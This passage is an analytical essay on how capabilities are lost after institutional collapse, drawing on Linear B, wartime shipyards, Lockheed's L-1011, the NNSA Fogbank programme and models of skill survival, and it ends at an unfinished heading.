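For about 250 years, scribes in the palaces of Mycenaean Greece kept accounts in a script called Linear B. The palaces collapsed around 1200 BC, and archaeologists have found no later Linear B. The next surviving Greek writing dates from about 800 BC and uses an alphabet adapted from the Phoenician one. The conventional view is that Greeks were illiterate for the four centuries in between.

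The usual explanation is that scribes had a single employer. According to Macmillan's *The Greek Dark Age*, a textbook account, probably only a few scribes knew the script, and they used it to track goods for the palaces. After the palaces collapsed, nobody needed the accounts or had a reason to train another scribe. Crafts with other customers lasted better. Potters kept working, though their decoration became simpler, and smiths took up iron. Construction of large stone buildings, which also depended on the palaces, stopped, and wall painting may have stopped too, according to History of Information's *Linear B and its Decipherment*.

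Waal (2024), in *Closing the Gap*, disputes both parts of the story about writing. About 6,000 clay documents survive, nearly all from palaces, and those at each site cover a year at most. She argues that they are a small remnant of what scribes wrote, mostly on palm leaves, wood or other materials that rotted. The most common tablets are shaped like palm leaves, and the round, complicated signs are easier to write with a pen than with a stylus in clay. Mycenaean kings also exchanged messages with the Hittite kings of Anatolia, who conducted their diplomacy by letter. If people used writing for more than palace accounts, it is more likely to have survived the palaces' fall.

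She also thinks the Greeks adopted the alphabet in or before the eleventh century BC. Early Greek inscriptions run left to right, right to left, or back and forth. Phoenician was consistently written right to left by the eleventh century, so it would be odd for Greeks who learned it in the ninth or eighth to go back to the variable directions of much older scripts. By the time Greek inscriptions appear, there are 33 local versions of the alphabet, and people were already using it for verse and dirty jokes scratched on rocks, which suggests it had been around for a while.

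Waal argues that the lack of surviving Greek inscriptions from the intervening centuries doesn't prove that people stopped writing. The last surviving tablet is unlikely to be the last thing anyone wrote, just as the last known fossil of a species is unlikely to be from the last animal that lived. In Cyprus, people must have kept writing between about 950 BC and the eighth century, even though no writing survives from that period, because the later Cypriot script continues the earlier one.

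Waal makes a good case that the gap was shorter than four hundred years. Her case that there was no gap at all is weaker, since an alphabet adopted in 1050 BC would still leave 150 years to account for. On either view, it is fairly certain that Linear B disappeared, and nobody could read it until Michael Ventris deciphered it in 1952. It is less certain that writing in general was lost.

### Losing institutions, people and equipment

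| Case | What failed | Capability | Time to loss | Time to return | Quality of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ireland, 1970 | Main banks | Clearing payments | Immediate, though cheques still passed as IOUs | About 9 months to normal service | Good, though writers dispute the effect on sales |
| Japan, 1941–46 | Factories, suppliers, access to materials | Manufacturing | 5 years to the low point, with the steepest fall in 1945 | About 15 years to the old peak | Good for totals, poor for single products |
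| Cambodia, 1975–79 | Money, markets, hospitals, doctors | Modern medicine | Under 4 years | School reopened in about a year; doctors still scarce after 40 | Survivor counts conflict |
| Greece, c. 1200 BC | Palaces | Linear B; perhaps all writing | Unknown, but probably within a working lifetime | Linear B never; writing after about 400 years, or under 200 if Waal is right | Weak, because most writing materials rot |

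Japan and Cambodia differ most in how many of their skilled people survived. Japan lost a third of its industrial machinery but had passed its old peak within two decades. Cambodia's medical faculty probably reopened a year after the Khmer Rouge fell, but with only a couple of dozen doctors to draw on, it couldn't train many students at once. Equipment is little help without people who know the trade, and those people can rebuild it if it is lost. The two countries and industries are too different to support a ratio of recovery times.

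Losing an institution has less predictable effects, because they depend on what else can do its job. Irish publicans could stand in for bankers for six months. In Greece, the palaces had been the scribes' only employers, and after they fell nobody else wanted accounts in Linear B. Planners assessing a skill would therefore do well to ask who would still pay for it if its main customer disappeared. The number of people who have the skill matters too, but it can be misleading on its own, since Greece may have had plenty of living scribes in 1190 BC and still lost the script.

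### The breakdowns nobody studies

All of these cases are famous, so they are a poor guide to what usually happens. Historians are more likely to write about a breakdown that destroyed something than about one that people coped with. Suppose that 100 institutions fail and 20 of the failures lead to a lasting loss of skill. If historians study 18 of those 20 but only 4 of the other 80, 82% of the cases they study will involve a lasting loss, even though the true share is 20%. These numbers are invented, but the bias could easily be large.

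The known cases are probably biased toward fast losses too. A craft that vanishes in ten years makes a better story than one that dwindles over 150, and archaeologists are more likely to notice it. Definitions of collapse like Tainter's, which include only rapid ones, add to the bias.

A reader who knew only Roman Britain would be too pessimistic about pottery, but the bias can also run toward optimism, as Ireland's bank closures show. People retell the 1970 closure because so little seemed to go wrong, and knowing only that case would make a reader too optimistic about bank failures. The 1966 closure was shorter and coincided with a clear slowdown, but it attracted much less research until Horgan and colleagues studied it.

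The best remedy is to start from a list of failures chosen without regard to what followed. The list could cover every nationwide bank closure of more than a month, or every palace that burned down, including those whose scribes moved to another palace. Very little of the evidence on lost skills comes from lists like this.

### How fast is typical?

Large comparative studies reduce the problem by including many societies, but they mostly don't measure how fast capabilities are lost. Luke Kemp's *Goliath's Curse* (2025) surveys more than 400 societies over five thousand years. He argues that states dominated by a wealthy elite become fragile as inequality grows, and that ordinary people were often better off after such states fell. *The Vulnerability of Aging States* (2023), an earlier statistical study of hundreds of pre-modern states by Kemp, the ecologist Marten Scheffer and others, found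 that a state's risk of ending rose for about its first two centuries and then levelled off. This helps estimate when a state might fail, but not how fast potters or scribes lose their skills afterwards.

Seshat, a databank of past societies that Peter Turchin and other researchers set up in 2011, comes closer because it records features such as writing, money and levels of administration. But its best-known analysis, published in 2018, sampled societies at hundred-year intervals, so a script that vanished in five years looks the same as one that took ninety. The databank could show whether writing usually survives the fall of a state, but not how many years it takes to disappear.

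In *Understanding Collapse* (2017), the archaeologist Guy Middleton argues that collapse is usually of a state or ruling system, and that writers exaggerate when they say whole civilisations or peoples collapsed. His examples include the Mycenaean palaces, which disappeared along with their kings while people went on speaking Greek, farming and making pots. If he is right, collapse has no typical speed, because the speed depends on which part of a society one measures.

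His objection is a strong argument against using a figure for whole societies to predict what happens to a single craft, but it does less to show that the losses were mild. Greek speakers survived the fall of the palaces even though the palace scribes' craft was lost. The cases here range from an immediate interruption to the slow loss of a craft over a working lifetime, and nobody has a sample good enough to show where in that range most losses fall.

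## Measuring how fast organisations forget how to make things

Aircraft makers record how many hours their workers put into each plane, which gives a much better measure of skill than archaeologists can get from potsherds. Since 1990, economists have used such records to estimate the forgetting rate, which is the share of an organisation's useful production experience that it loses each month or year. The estimates range from zero to about a quarter a month. They come from firms that could still make the product, only more slowly, so they can't directly show how long a firm stays able to make it at all. The evidence on how long that ability lasts is a handful of case histories, including a US government audit that describes how a federal programme struggled to remake a material it had made in the 1980s.

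### Letting experience wear away

In 1936 T. P. Wright observed that factories needed less labour for each aeroplane as they built more of them. Engineers came to expect a fall of about 20% each time total output doubled. Benkard, in *Learning and Forgetting* (2000), writes this learning curve as

L = A × E^θ

where L is the labour needed for the next plane, E is the firm's experience, A is the labour needed when E is 1, and θ is a negative number that sets how fast the firm learns. In the traditional version, E simply counts the planes made so far. Doubling E cuts the labour by a share equal to 1 − 2^θ, which is 20% when θ is about −0.32.

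On this version, a plane finished ten years ago counts as much as one finished last month. Linda Argote, Sara Beckman and Dennis Epple dropped that assumption in their 1990 study of wartime shipyards and let old experience lose value:

E_t = δE_(t−1) + q_(t−1)

E_t is the firm's experience in month t, q_(t−1) is the number of units it made the month before, and δ is the share of its experience it keeps from one month to the next. The firm forgets nothing if δ is 1, and its forgetting rate is 4% a month if δ is 0.96.

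An imaginary factory has built three planes a month for many years and loses 4% of its experience each month (δ = 0.96). Its experience settles at 75 planes' worth, where the monthly loss equals the three planes' worth it gains. If it closes for a year, its experience drops to 46, a loss of 39%. How much this raises the labour needed to build a plane depends on the learning curve. The first plane after the closure takes 17% more labour than the last one before it if a doubling of experience cuts labour by 20%, and 43% more if a doubling cuts labour by 40%. The share of its experience that a firm loses can therefore be very different from the share of its ability that it loses.

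Forgetting is almost impossible to detect when production is steady. Benkard points out that the same records might fit a firm that learns at 20% and forgets nothing, or one that learns at 25% and forgets 5%. Researchers need data from a producer whose output rose and fell sharply to tell the two apart.

Monthly rates also sound milder than they are. A firm that loses a share m of its experience each month loses 1 − (1 − m)^12 in a year without production:

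| Lost per month | Lost in a year | Time until half is gone |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 31% | 23 months |
| 4% | 39% | 17 months |
| 6% | 52% | 11 months |
| 15% | 86% | 4 months |
| 25% | 97% | Under 2½ months |

### How much did the shipyards forget?

During the Second World War, American shipyards mass-produced a standard cargo vessel called the Liberty ship. The labour needed for each ship fell by more than half between December 1941 and December 1944, so the yards were clearly learning. Argote, Beckman and Epple concluded that the yards were also forgetting 15% to 25% of what they had learned each month, according to a passage from César Hidalgo's book *The Infinite Alphabet* quoted by the blogger kingcnut in *The Organisational Forgetting Curve*. At those rates, a yard that stood idle for a year would have lost more than 85% of what it had learned.

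However, hours per ship could rise for reasons other than forgetting. Some yards switched from Liberty ships to the newer Victory ship and sent workers home while they prepared. An economist who treated all the ships as one product would mistake the extra hours spent on an unfamiliar design for forgetting.

Thompson (2007), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, went back to the original records in the National Archives. He allowed for changes in what each yard built and tried other forms of the learning curve. His estimated rates of forgetting were "much smaller than previously reported, and may well be zero".

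Hidalgo, who studies how economies gain and lose knowledge, describes the same work differently. His Financial Times essay *How economies forget* (2026) credits Thompson with finding that shipyards lost 3% to 6% of their knowledge every month, which he converts to roughly 40% to 50% a year. The conversion is slightly off, since those rates compound to between 31% and 52%. The larger problem is that a loss of about half in a year is very different from a loss that may be zero.

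Both descriptions could be accurate if some of Thompson's calculations gave 3% to 6% and others gave rates he could not distinguish from zero. But the essay leaves out Thompson's conclusion that the rate might be as low as zero. *Learning by Doing in a Multi-Product Manufacturing Environment* (Egelman, Epple and colleagues, 2013) also lists his paper among the studies that found little or no loss. This is telling because Argote and Epple, who co-wrote it, were two of the three economists whose estimate Thompson had revised. A planner could reasonably use 6% a month as a pessimistic figure for the shipyards, but not present it as Thompson's finding.

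### Lockheed's airliner

The strongest evidence for fast forgetting comes from the Lockheed L-1011 TriStar, a passenger jet. Lockheed built 250 between 1970 and 1984 and lost several billion dollars. Demand for air travel was erratic and a rival firm was selling a very similar plane, so Lockheed's output swung between 4 and 42 planes a year. Benkard obtained Lockheed's figures for the direct labour hours spent on each plane.

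For Lockheed's first 112 planes, the hours needed to build each one followed an ordinary learning curve, falling by about 30% with each doubling of experience. Plane 112, built in the fifth year, took 226,000 hours, about a sixth as many as the first. The hours then began to rise and reached another peak at plane 181, completed in March 1980, when Lockheed's added experience should have made them lower than ever.

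An ordinary learning curve can't produce that rise. When Benkard let experience decay over time, the same equation fitted both halves of the record, and a standard measure of its total error fell from 12.9 to 2.9. He then allowed for the version of the plane with a shorter fuselage that Lockheed introduced in 1978. Only about 70% of the work on one version counted as practice for the other. With both changes, he estimated that Lockheed kept about 96% of its experience from month to month, or 61% over a year.

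Benkard's explanation for losing so much know-how in a year is that workers left or changed jobs. When orders fell, Lockheed laid people off, and when orders returned it often couldn't get the same people back. Its agreement with the machinists' union also included "bumping rights", which let a senior worker facing a layoff take the job of a junior one, who could then take the job of someone more junior still. When a job opened up, the firm had to fill it from inside if possible, which left another job to fill, so one opening could move as many as ten people. As a result, many of Lockheed's experienced workers could be new to their current jobs. Individual workers may also have forgotten some tasks, because a single assembly could take four weeks and they repeated some tasks only rarely.

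Benkard also considered other explanations. If Lockheed had been keeping idle workers on the payroll, hours per plane should have peaked when output was lowest, but they peaked when output was high. If the trouble had been building two versions at once, the short version should have been hard to build at first and then become easier. Instead, its production became less efficient for about two years, although the range of planes hadn't changed and output was growing.

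Hidalgo also uses the L-1011, but he writes that its cost rose with each unit, whereas in Benkard's data the labour hours per plane fell for the first 112 planes. Hidalgo reports that the cost rose from $20 million a plane in 1975 to $29 million in 1982. American consumer prices rose by nearly 80% over those years, so unless his figures are already adjusted for inflation, the plane was getting cheaper in real terms. Labour hours are better evidence because inflation doesn't affect them.

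### Missing skills or missing parts

Morris Kleiner, Jerry Nickelsburg and Adam Pilarski think that Benkard mistook other disruptions for forgetting. In *Organizational and individual learning and forgetting* (2012), they argue that studies with too little data on what was happening inside a factory can produce large forgetting rates that aren't real. Nickelsburg and Pilarski had analysed the costs of the MD-80 jet as economists at its maker, McDonnell Douglas, in the 1980s.

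*Is forgetting a problem?* (Clement 2011) describes how the researchers tested this, starting with strikes, since striking workers get no practice. At both McDonnell Douglas and Lockheed, costs rose slightly just before and after a strike and soon went back to normal. The researchers think this is because supervisors and managers took the strikers' places on the line, so the firm kept its knowledge even if some individuals got rusty.

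They then modelled the cost of each MD-80 using three factors that earlier studies had left out: strikes, parts shortages, and airliners grounded for maintenance. Grounded airliners matter because an airline may insist that the manufacturer take a part from an unfinished plane to repair one. The model followed actual costs closely, even through an expensive period when the factory was increasing its output. They also applied it to the L-1011, using an indirect measure of parts shortages because they had no data from Lockheed. Forgetting then had a much smaller role, though they didn't rule it out.

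The strike evidence against Benkard's explanation is weaker than it looks, because people generally return to their old jobs after a strike. A strike doesn't scatter a workforce or set off a chain of bumping as a layoff does, so Benkard could be right even if every strike were harmless. He had also ruled out a three-month strike at Lockheed in late 1977 as the cause of the rise in hours, because output was already very low and hours peaked again more than two years later.

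Parts shortages are a more serious challenge to the estimate of 4% a month. A factory that raises its output quickly is likely to run short of parts and to fill up with people who are new to their jobs, and either will add hours to each plane. Newspapers at the time reported that Lockheed was having great difficulty increasing production after 1978, which would fit either explanation. Without Lockheed's own records of missing parts, nobody can tell how much of the rise in hours each caused. The estimate is therefore more likely to be too high than too low, even for Lockheed.

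The dispute matters more after a state or payment system has failed, because shortages of parts and materials can then be widespread, as they were in Russia in 1991. A factory short of parts might need twice as many hours to build a tractor even if its workers remembered everything, and it would need bearings and steel more than instructors. Applying Benkard's equation to its records would probably still give a very high estimate of forgetting.

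### Firms that forgot little

Egelman and colleagues had much richer records than the shipyard or aircraft studies. They followed an American-owned factory that made high-technology components in a developing country, using ten years of weekly data, interviews with managers and engineers, and time on the production floor. They found no evidence that the factory lost knowledge. It often made several generations of its main product at once, and lessons from the older ones carried over quickly to the newer ones.

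They also point out that a change of product can look like forgetting. Workers used to making one product may bring to another methods that don't suit it. Productivity then falls, and a researcher who hasn't allowed for the change will think that the factory has lost experience.

Office work may be less vulnerable. *Learning and Knowledge Depreciation in Professional Services* reports "virtually no depreciation of knowledge" over seven years of projects at a firm of architects and engineers. Perhaps the firm's drawings and calculations preserved more of what its staff knew than a shipyard's paperwork could. But one firm that stayed in business throughout is too little evidence to conclude that design skills last longer than manual ones.

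Some of the variation may come from the kind of task. In *Forgetting and the Learning Curve*, a laboratory study, 35 paid volunteers spent four to eight hours learning tasks that included taking apart and reassembling a mechanical device, and returned up to 114 days later. They forgot much of the tasks that involved following a procedure, but the loss was perhaps negligible for tasks that need continuous control, as riding a bicycle does. How much they forgot depended on how much they had learned and how long they had been away, not on how fast they had learned. Results from people who trained for a day can't tell us much about a glassblower with twenty years' practice, but they suggest that after a long closure a furnace crew might have more trouble with the start-up sequence than with blowing glass.

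Egelman and colleagues count more studies that found significant forgetting than studies that found little or none. I would not average the studies' estimates, because the firms differ in ways that should affect the rate, such as how many people leave and how much the firm writes down. A forgetting rate of 4% a month is a defensible pessimistic guess for a factory with heavy layoffs, and zero is a reasonable starting point for a short interruption at a factory that keeps its core staff.

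### Slower, or unable

Lockheed was still delivering airliners when its labour hours per aircraft peaked. So a forgetting rate, even a correct one, measures the loss of output per worker in a firm that still has people, tools, suppliers and a product to sell. It does not show when a firm can no longer make the product.

The equation gives strange answers when used for that purpose. In the imaginary factory with 75 planes' worth of experience, nine years of closure would reduce that experience to less than one plane's worth, so the next plane would take more labour than the first did. That seems too pessimistic if the drawings and machines are still there and some of the old staff would come back. If everyone who understood the work has died and the machines have been scrapped, the equation is too optimistic, because it still predicts that enough hours of labour will produce a plane. Combining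 a forgetting rate with the survival of staff and equipment requires a fuller method of estimation.

Hidalgo's essay includes two cases closer to a real loss of ability. In 2008 the last factory making film for Polaroid cameras, in the Netherlands, was about to close when the entrepreneur Florian Kaps bought it and kept on a small, experienced crew. Although they had the original equipment, they took years to make good colour film. Hidalgo attributes the delay to broken teams and routines, but part of it was a supply problem, because some of the original chemicals were no longer made.

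His other case is the US space shuttle, which last flew in July 2011. For nearly a decade afterwards, the United States paid for seats on Russian capsules to send its astronauts to orbit. But the government had chosen to replace the shuttle with new spacecraft, and designing those would have taken years even if every shuttle engineer had stayed. The gap is good evidence of how long a country can go without a capability after it breaks up the team, but it reveals little about how much the engineers forgot.

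In *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* (1995), Mackenzie and Spinardi argue that the practical skills needed to build nuclear weapons could be lost, contrary to the common claim that the weapons cannot be uninvented. They say designers rely on judgement they learned by working alongside experienced designers, and that documents record only part of it. If the work stops for long enough and the last designers have no successors, a country that wanted the weapons again would have to reinvent some of what it once knew.

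People who rebuild a technology knowing that it once worked, and who have papers and samples, start well ahead of its original inventors. They may also have better tools. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, therefore treats the erosion of tacit knowledge as one part of dismantling a weapons complex, along with changes to its materials, institutions and governance. In his view, letting the experts retire would not be enough to make disarmament hard to reverse.

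### An agency that had done it before

The United States has unintentionally tested this argument on a small scale. In 2000 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency that maintains American warheads, began a programme to refurbish one type of submarine-launched warhead. The programme needed Fogbank, a material the weapons complex had last made in the 1980s. *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), an audit by GAO, the investigative office of the US Congress, reports that the agency had kept few records of the process, almost all the staff who understood production had retired or left, and workers had dismantled the factory, apart from a pilot plant for small test batches.

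NNSA recognised all this at the start. It listed the material among the programme's highest risks and drew up a sensible plan with three parts, none of which it carried out properly:

| The plan | What NNSA did |
|---|---|
| Open a new factory early enough to allow two years of trial production | Opened it about a year late |
| Use the pilot plant to relearn the process in the meantime | Ran it from 2000 to 2003, then moved the money to other programmes; paid for some further work from 2004 |
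| Develop a substitute that was easier to make | Considered one in 2000, dropped the idea, and returned to it only in 2007 |

The reasons were mostly managerial. The building schedule left no time for delays, although this was the first new manufacturing facility at the site in thirty years. NNSA and its contractor disagreed about which safety rules applied. The manager responsible for refurbishing the warhead had no authority over the people building the factory, so he couldn't end the delay. NNSA abandoned the substitute partly because the Navy preferred a material with a proven record, and partly because it had made the original before and was confident it could do so again.

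In March 2007 NNSA found problems with the final batches. It made the material a priority for its laboratories and factories, but still finished the first refurbished warhead a year late, in September 2008. The overrun was $69 million: $22 million to fix production, $23 million to develop the substitute, and $24 million to keep the assembly plant ready during the delay, including keeping its technicians in practice.

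Recovering the lost skill took about two and a half years, if we count from the opening of the factory around early 2006 to the first finished warhead. Several years of planning, construction and intermittent work at the pilot plant came before that. The one-year slip is a poor measure of the recovery time because NNSA already expected to need two years of trial production, and GAO found that the late opening of the factory matched the delay to the programme almost exactly. The $69 million is also a poor measure of what the missing knowledge was worth, because it excludes the cost of building the factory and includes money spent on waiting.

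By the definitions in the invented glassworks example, this was clearly a restart loss, because the factory had gone. It was close to a know-how loss but probably not quite one, since only "almost all" of the experts had left, and a few records and a working pilot plant remained. Mackenzie and Spinardi were right that an organisation can't count on repeating its own past work from the files, but an agency with money, laboratories and a strong reason to succeed recovered the skill within a decade. Better computer models also helped. In 2000 the laboratory's models weren't good enough for judging a substitute, but by 2007 they had improved enough for NNSA to try one.

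The same audit reports that NNSA, while refurbishing a different weapon, failed to produce a replacement for a material it no longer made. The agency avoided a longer delay by recovering the material from weapons that were being dismantled, and it needed less because the government had cut the number of weapons to refurbish by about two-thirds. Smiths in fifth-century Britain similarly reused Roman iron. In both cases, salvage kept the work going but gave nobody practice in making the material.

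NNSA's review of an earlier refurbishment had already warned against assuming that "we did it before so we can do it again". Others had made a plan to deal with this risk, but the programme still lost a year because nobody with authority over the money and the building work made sure that the relearning happened.

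## Estimating how long a capability will survive

A planner wants to know when a particular capability will be lost, and in what sense. Forgetting rates, coin finds and counts of surviving doctors each provide part of the answer. A rough estimate needs only a few numbers, most of which people in the industry can supply. It should give three dates, because output, the ability to restart and know-how disappear at different times.

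1. Name the capability by product, quality, scale and place. "Medicine" is too broad to date, but "thirty safe births a week at this hospital" is specific enough.
2. List the inputs and skills that production can't do without, including power, transport and a way to pay people.
3. Find the smallest buffer. It dates the output loss.
4. Find what decays while production is stopped and would be hard to replace. This dates the restart loss.
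5. For each skill, count the practitioners and estimate how many leave each year. This dates the know-how loss.
6. Compare the results with historical cases in which something similar failed.
7. State a range, with the assumptions behind each end of it.

### A worked example

This illustration uses an invented country with invented numbers. Five workshops there rebuild forty large electrical transformers a year, and each transformer has to pass a standard set of tests. On 1 January the payment system fails and imports stop. The workshops have these stocks:

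| Input | How long it lasts at the normal rate |
|---|---|
| Insulating paper | 9 weeks |
| Cash for wages | 12 weeks |
| Copper | 20 weeks |
| Oil | 26 weeks |

The paper runs out first, so the output loss comes in early March. Extra copper would not delay it. Doubling the stock of paper would delay it by only three weeks, because the workshops would then run out of money for wages.

Sometimes a little of the scarce input keeps arriving. If S is the stock, u the weekly use and r the weekly resupply, the stock lasts S/(u − r) weeks. A local mill that supplied a quarter of the paper would make a nine-week stock last twelve weeks. Once the stock ran out, the workshops could still rebuild about ten transformers a year if they found a way to pay their staff. An estimate should therefore include whether output will stop or only fall.

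How long the idle workshops will remain able to restart depends on what happens to their equipment and suppliers. Testing instruments drift out of adjustment, but technicians can fix that within weeks. The drying ovens will probably rust beyond repair after two winters in unheated buildings. The country's only maker of large porcelain insulators can survive about eight months without orders before it sells its presses. The workshops will therefore lose the ability to restart after about eight months if the country still can't import insulators, and after about two years if it can.

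Know-how lasts longer. The country has 400 people who can wind a large transformer, and nobody is training more. Suppose the trade needs at least 25 of them, enough for two crews of ten and five instructors. If N₀ is the number of practitioners now, N_min the practitioner threshold and d the share who leave each year, the time left is

t = ln(N₀/N_min)/d

With an exit rate of 8% a year, t = ln(400/25)/0.08, or about 35 years. At 30% a year it is about 9. (The formula assumes that people leave continuously. If they all left at the end of each year, the answers would be 33 and 8.)

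The exit rate should include only people who can no longer do the work or teach it, because they have died, emigrated or gone too long without practice. It should not include a winder who has left the industry to mend tractors in the next town, because the country still has the skill. A rate of 30% might fit a country that people are fleeing, and 8% one where most of them stay.

The exit rate affects the estimate much more than the starting number of people. Starting with 800 winders instead of 400 adds less than nine years at an 8% exit rate, while halving that rate adds 35 years. A wrong threshold changes the estimate moderately, since a threshold of 50 gives 26 years and a threshold of 10 gives 46.

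A constant exit rate also does not account for age. Suppose the winders' ages range evenly from 20 to 65 and nobody over 65 can work or teach. Old age alone would reduce them to 25 in about 42 years. If another 8% a year left for other reasons, the decline would take about 25 years. An exit rate of 30% a year for three years and 8% afterwards gives a similar result, about 26 years.

The country may lose another skill before it loses winding. If only thirty people can test a finished transformer, the country needs at least five of them, and their number also falls by 8% a year, testing will last about 22 years. After that, the country could not safely put new transformers into service, even if it still had people who could wind them.

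### Long gaps between orders

*Use it or lose it* (Arinyo i Prats, Sandgathe and colleagues, 2025) uses almost the same formula to study whether Neanderthals could have forgotten how to light campfires from wildfires. In one version of the model, a group starts with 43 experts and loses about two-thirds of those remaining every four years that nobody uses the skill, so less than one expert is left after about 15 years. Across the simulations, the speed of forgetting mattered more than the number of experts, as it does for the winders.

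Irregular wildfires did even more harm. When fires came at even intervals, the group could keep the skill for 1,000 years as long as the interval was under 15 years. As the intervals became more irregular, the longest average interval that the skill could survive fell to about nine years, then five, then three, because one unusually long gap was enough for the group to lose the skill.

The same thing can happen to an industry that depends on occasional large orders. If the transformer workshops get a major order every five years on average, a planner needs to know the longest likely gap between orders. The wildfire figures are too pessimistic to use directly, because a 1,000-year period has many more chances for a long gap than the twenty or thirty years that most plans cover.

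### When several skills have to survive

Suppose rebuilding a transformer takes ten skills, and each has a 90% chance of surviving the next twenty years. If the skills survive independently of one another, the chance of keeping all ten is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. For a 90% chance of keeping all ten, each skill would need about a 99% chance of surviving.

Skills in one industry are unlikely to be independent, since the same war, epidemic or loss of customers can affect all of them. In every row of this table, each skill still has a 90% chance of surviving:

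| How the losses are related | All ten survive | All ten disappear |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 35% | 1 in 10 billion |
| A 5% chance of a disaster that ends all ten; otherwise independent | 55% | 5% |
| All survive or disappear together | 90% | 10% |

If losses are correlated, the full set of skills is more likely to survive, but losing all of them also becomes a serious possibility. When losses are independent, the most likely result is that exactly one skill is missing, and people in the other nine trades can help rebuild it. After a shared disaster, there may be nobody left to help. Arinyo i Prats and colleagues give the example of the Polar Inuit of north-west Greenland, who lost their elders in an epidemic in the 1820s. When European explorers visited in the middle of the century, people remembered kayaks, bows and arrows, fish spears and a type of igloo entrance that kept heat in,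 but no longer knew how to make them.

A 90% estimate of a skill's survival has to include the risk of a disaster that would end all the skills at once. Someone who asked each trade about retirements and recruitment would probably leave that risk out. If ten skills each have an independent 90% chance of surviving, adding a 5% chance of such a disaster lowers the chance of keeping every skill from 35% to 33%, but raises the chance of losing them all from almost nothing to 5%.

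### Checking against history and giving a range

A historical case is a useful check on an estimate if production stopped for a similar reason. Wheel-made pots became rare within about 8 to 28 years after British potters lost their customers, though some potters could have taught the craft for longer. An estimate of 20 to 35 years for the transformer workers is therefore plausible if they lose their customers but most of them stay alive and in the country. If a regime were killing or expelling them, even nine years would be too long, since Cambodia lost nearly all its doctors in under four years.

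Because the known cases lean towards dramatic losses, they are better for finding out what the estimate has missed than for averaging. The final answer for the transformer industry might be:

| Loss | Early estimate | Late estimate | What makes the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 9 weeks | 12 weeks | Extra paper |
| Restart | 8 months after orders stop | About 2 years | Whether the country can import insulators |
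| Know-how | 9 years | About 40 years; most likely 20 to 35 | How many people emigrate, and whether the testers last |

The estimated range for how long know-how will last is wide, but it rules out losing the trade's know-how in the first year, when the urgent problem is paper, and it gives a deadline for training.

### Where a practitioner threshold could come from

The winders' threshold of 25 came from counting the people needed to do the job and teach it. *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (Henrich, 2004) gives a more general reason why a craft might need a minimum number of people.

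In his model, every learner tries to copy the most skilled person in the group. Most copies are worse than the original, but a few are better, through luck or experiment. A larger group makes more attempts, so its best learner is more likely to match or beat the previous expert. From one generation to the next, average skill changes by

Δz̄ = −α + β(0.577 + ln N)

where N is the number of learners, α is how far a typical copy falls short of the original, and β measures how much the copies vary. Setting the change to zero gives the critical population:

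N* = exp(α/β − 0.577)

Below N*, average skill declines. The threshold is higher for skills that are hard to copy, because α is large compared with β. A craft needs about 25 learners if α/β is 3.8, 83 if it is 5, and about 1,670 if it is 8, so a small error in the ratio can change the answer a lot. Henrich hoped that experiments would measure α and β for real tools. Without those measurements, a planner can't get a usable number from the formula.

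Henrich applied the model to Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from mainland Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, Tasmanians had about two dozen kinds of tool, while people across the strait had hundreds more. At Rocky Cape, archaeologists found three stone tools for every bone tool from 7,000 years ago, and fifteen for every bone tool from 4,000 years ago. Bone tools disappeared soon afterwards. Henrich estimates that Tasmania had about 800 effective learners. By his equation, a group that size can maintain skills with an α/β of up to about 7.3, so Tasmanians could have kept improving their stone tools while losing harder crafts.

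Even if Henrich is right, we can infer little from the example about how quickly a modern industry would lose a skill. Bone tools lasted more than six thousand years after the seas rose. In his model, each generation still learns the craft, only slightly less well. Nobody is learning the skill in the transformer industry, so it will last no longer than the people who have it now.

### The dispute over Tasmania

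In *Tasmanian Knowledge and Skill*, the anthropologist Dwight Read (2006) argues that Tasmanians had tools good enough for their needs. He thinks people are more likely to lose skills because they change their technology or their way of getting food than because they have too few experts to copy.

Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, object that Henrich's result depends on everyone copying the best person. In their simulations, the link between population size and cultural complexity disappears if children learn only from a parent or if people copy whatever is most common. People can also make up for having fewer gifted learners by practising more. And a group may well keep using nets even if its catch falls from 100 fish a day to 90.

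Vaesen and colleagues also dispute the Tasmanian evidence. They say bone points are the only artefact Tasmanians are known to have stopped making, and that these were easy to make by breaking a long bone and rubbing the end to a point. Tasmanians went on making woven baskets and seaworthy bark canoes, which were harder to make. The critics count eight studies that tested population size alongside at least one rival explanation, and only two found that larger populations had more complex tools.

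Henrich, Boyd and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*, reply that the original paper had already allowed for learning from parents. If only a fraction p of learners copy the best person, skill changes p times as fast, but the threshold stays the same. That version of the equation assumes children lose nothing on average when they copy a parent, which seems generous. They answer the negative studies more convincingly, pointing out that those studies used census populations, whereas the theory concerns everyone who exchanges knowledge. A small band in regular contact with its neighbours may belong to a very large group of learners.

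Other evidence is mixed too. Collard, one of the critics, had found support for the theory in a study of 40 groups of farmers and herders, where the larger groups had richer and more complex toolkits (Collard, Ruttle and colleagues, 2013, *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies*). Henrich and colleagues cite laboratory experiments in which larger groups did better. But when people made paper planes over several experimental generations, the smaller groups improved most (Fay, De Kleine and colleagues, 2019, *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution*).

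The critics have a strong case against calculating a threshold from population size alone, but a small group of practitioners can still lose a craft through bad luck. In *Cultural specialization as a double-edged sword*, Ben-Oren, Kolodny and Creanza (2023) simulated this by letting groups of fixed size invent and lose tools at random. A group of ten had anywhere from zero to twelve tools. In a group of 1,000, the lowest total was about 7% below the highest.

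For a real industry, it is better to work out the threshold from the job itself, as with the winders, and then try other values. Heritage Crafts, a British charity, does something similar for traditional crafts. According to its press release *Craft skills remain under threat with 20 new additions*, it looks at the number of craftspeople and trainees, their average age and the opportunities to learn. It then judges whether the craft is likely to be passed on to the next generation, without using the same minimum number for every craft.

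Crafts with very few practitioners can last a long time in a working economy, as evidence from the UK suggests. IHBC's *Heritage Crafts Red List of Endangered Crafts 2025 published* (2025) reports that 62 crafts were critically endangered in 2023 and that no craft died out in the next two years. If each of the 62 had faced an independent 3% chance of dying out each year, the chance of losing none would have been only about 2%. But these crafts still had customers, a working currency and in some cases grants from the charity Heritage Crafts, so they might disappear much faster in a breakdown.

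### Can ancient cases guide modern estimates?

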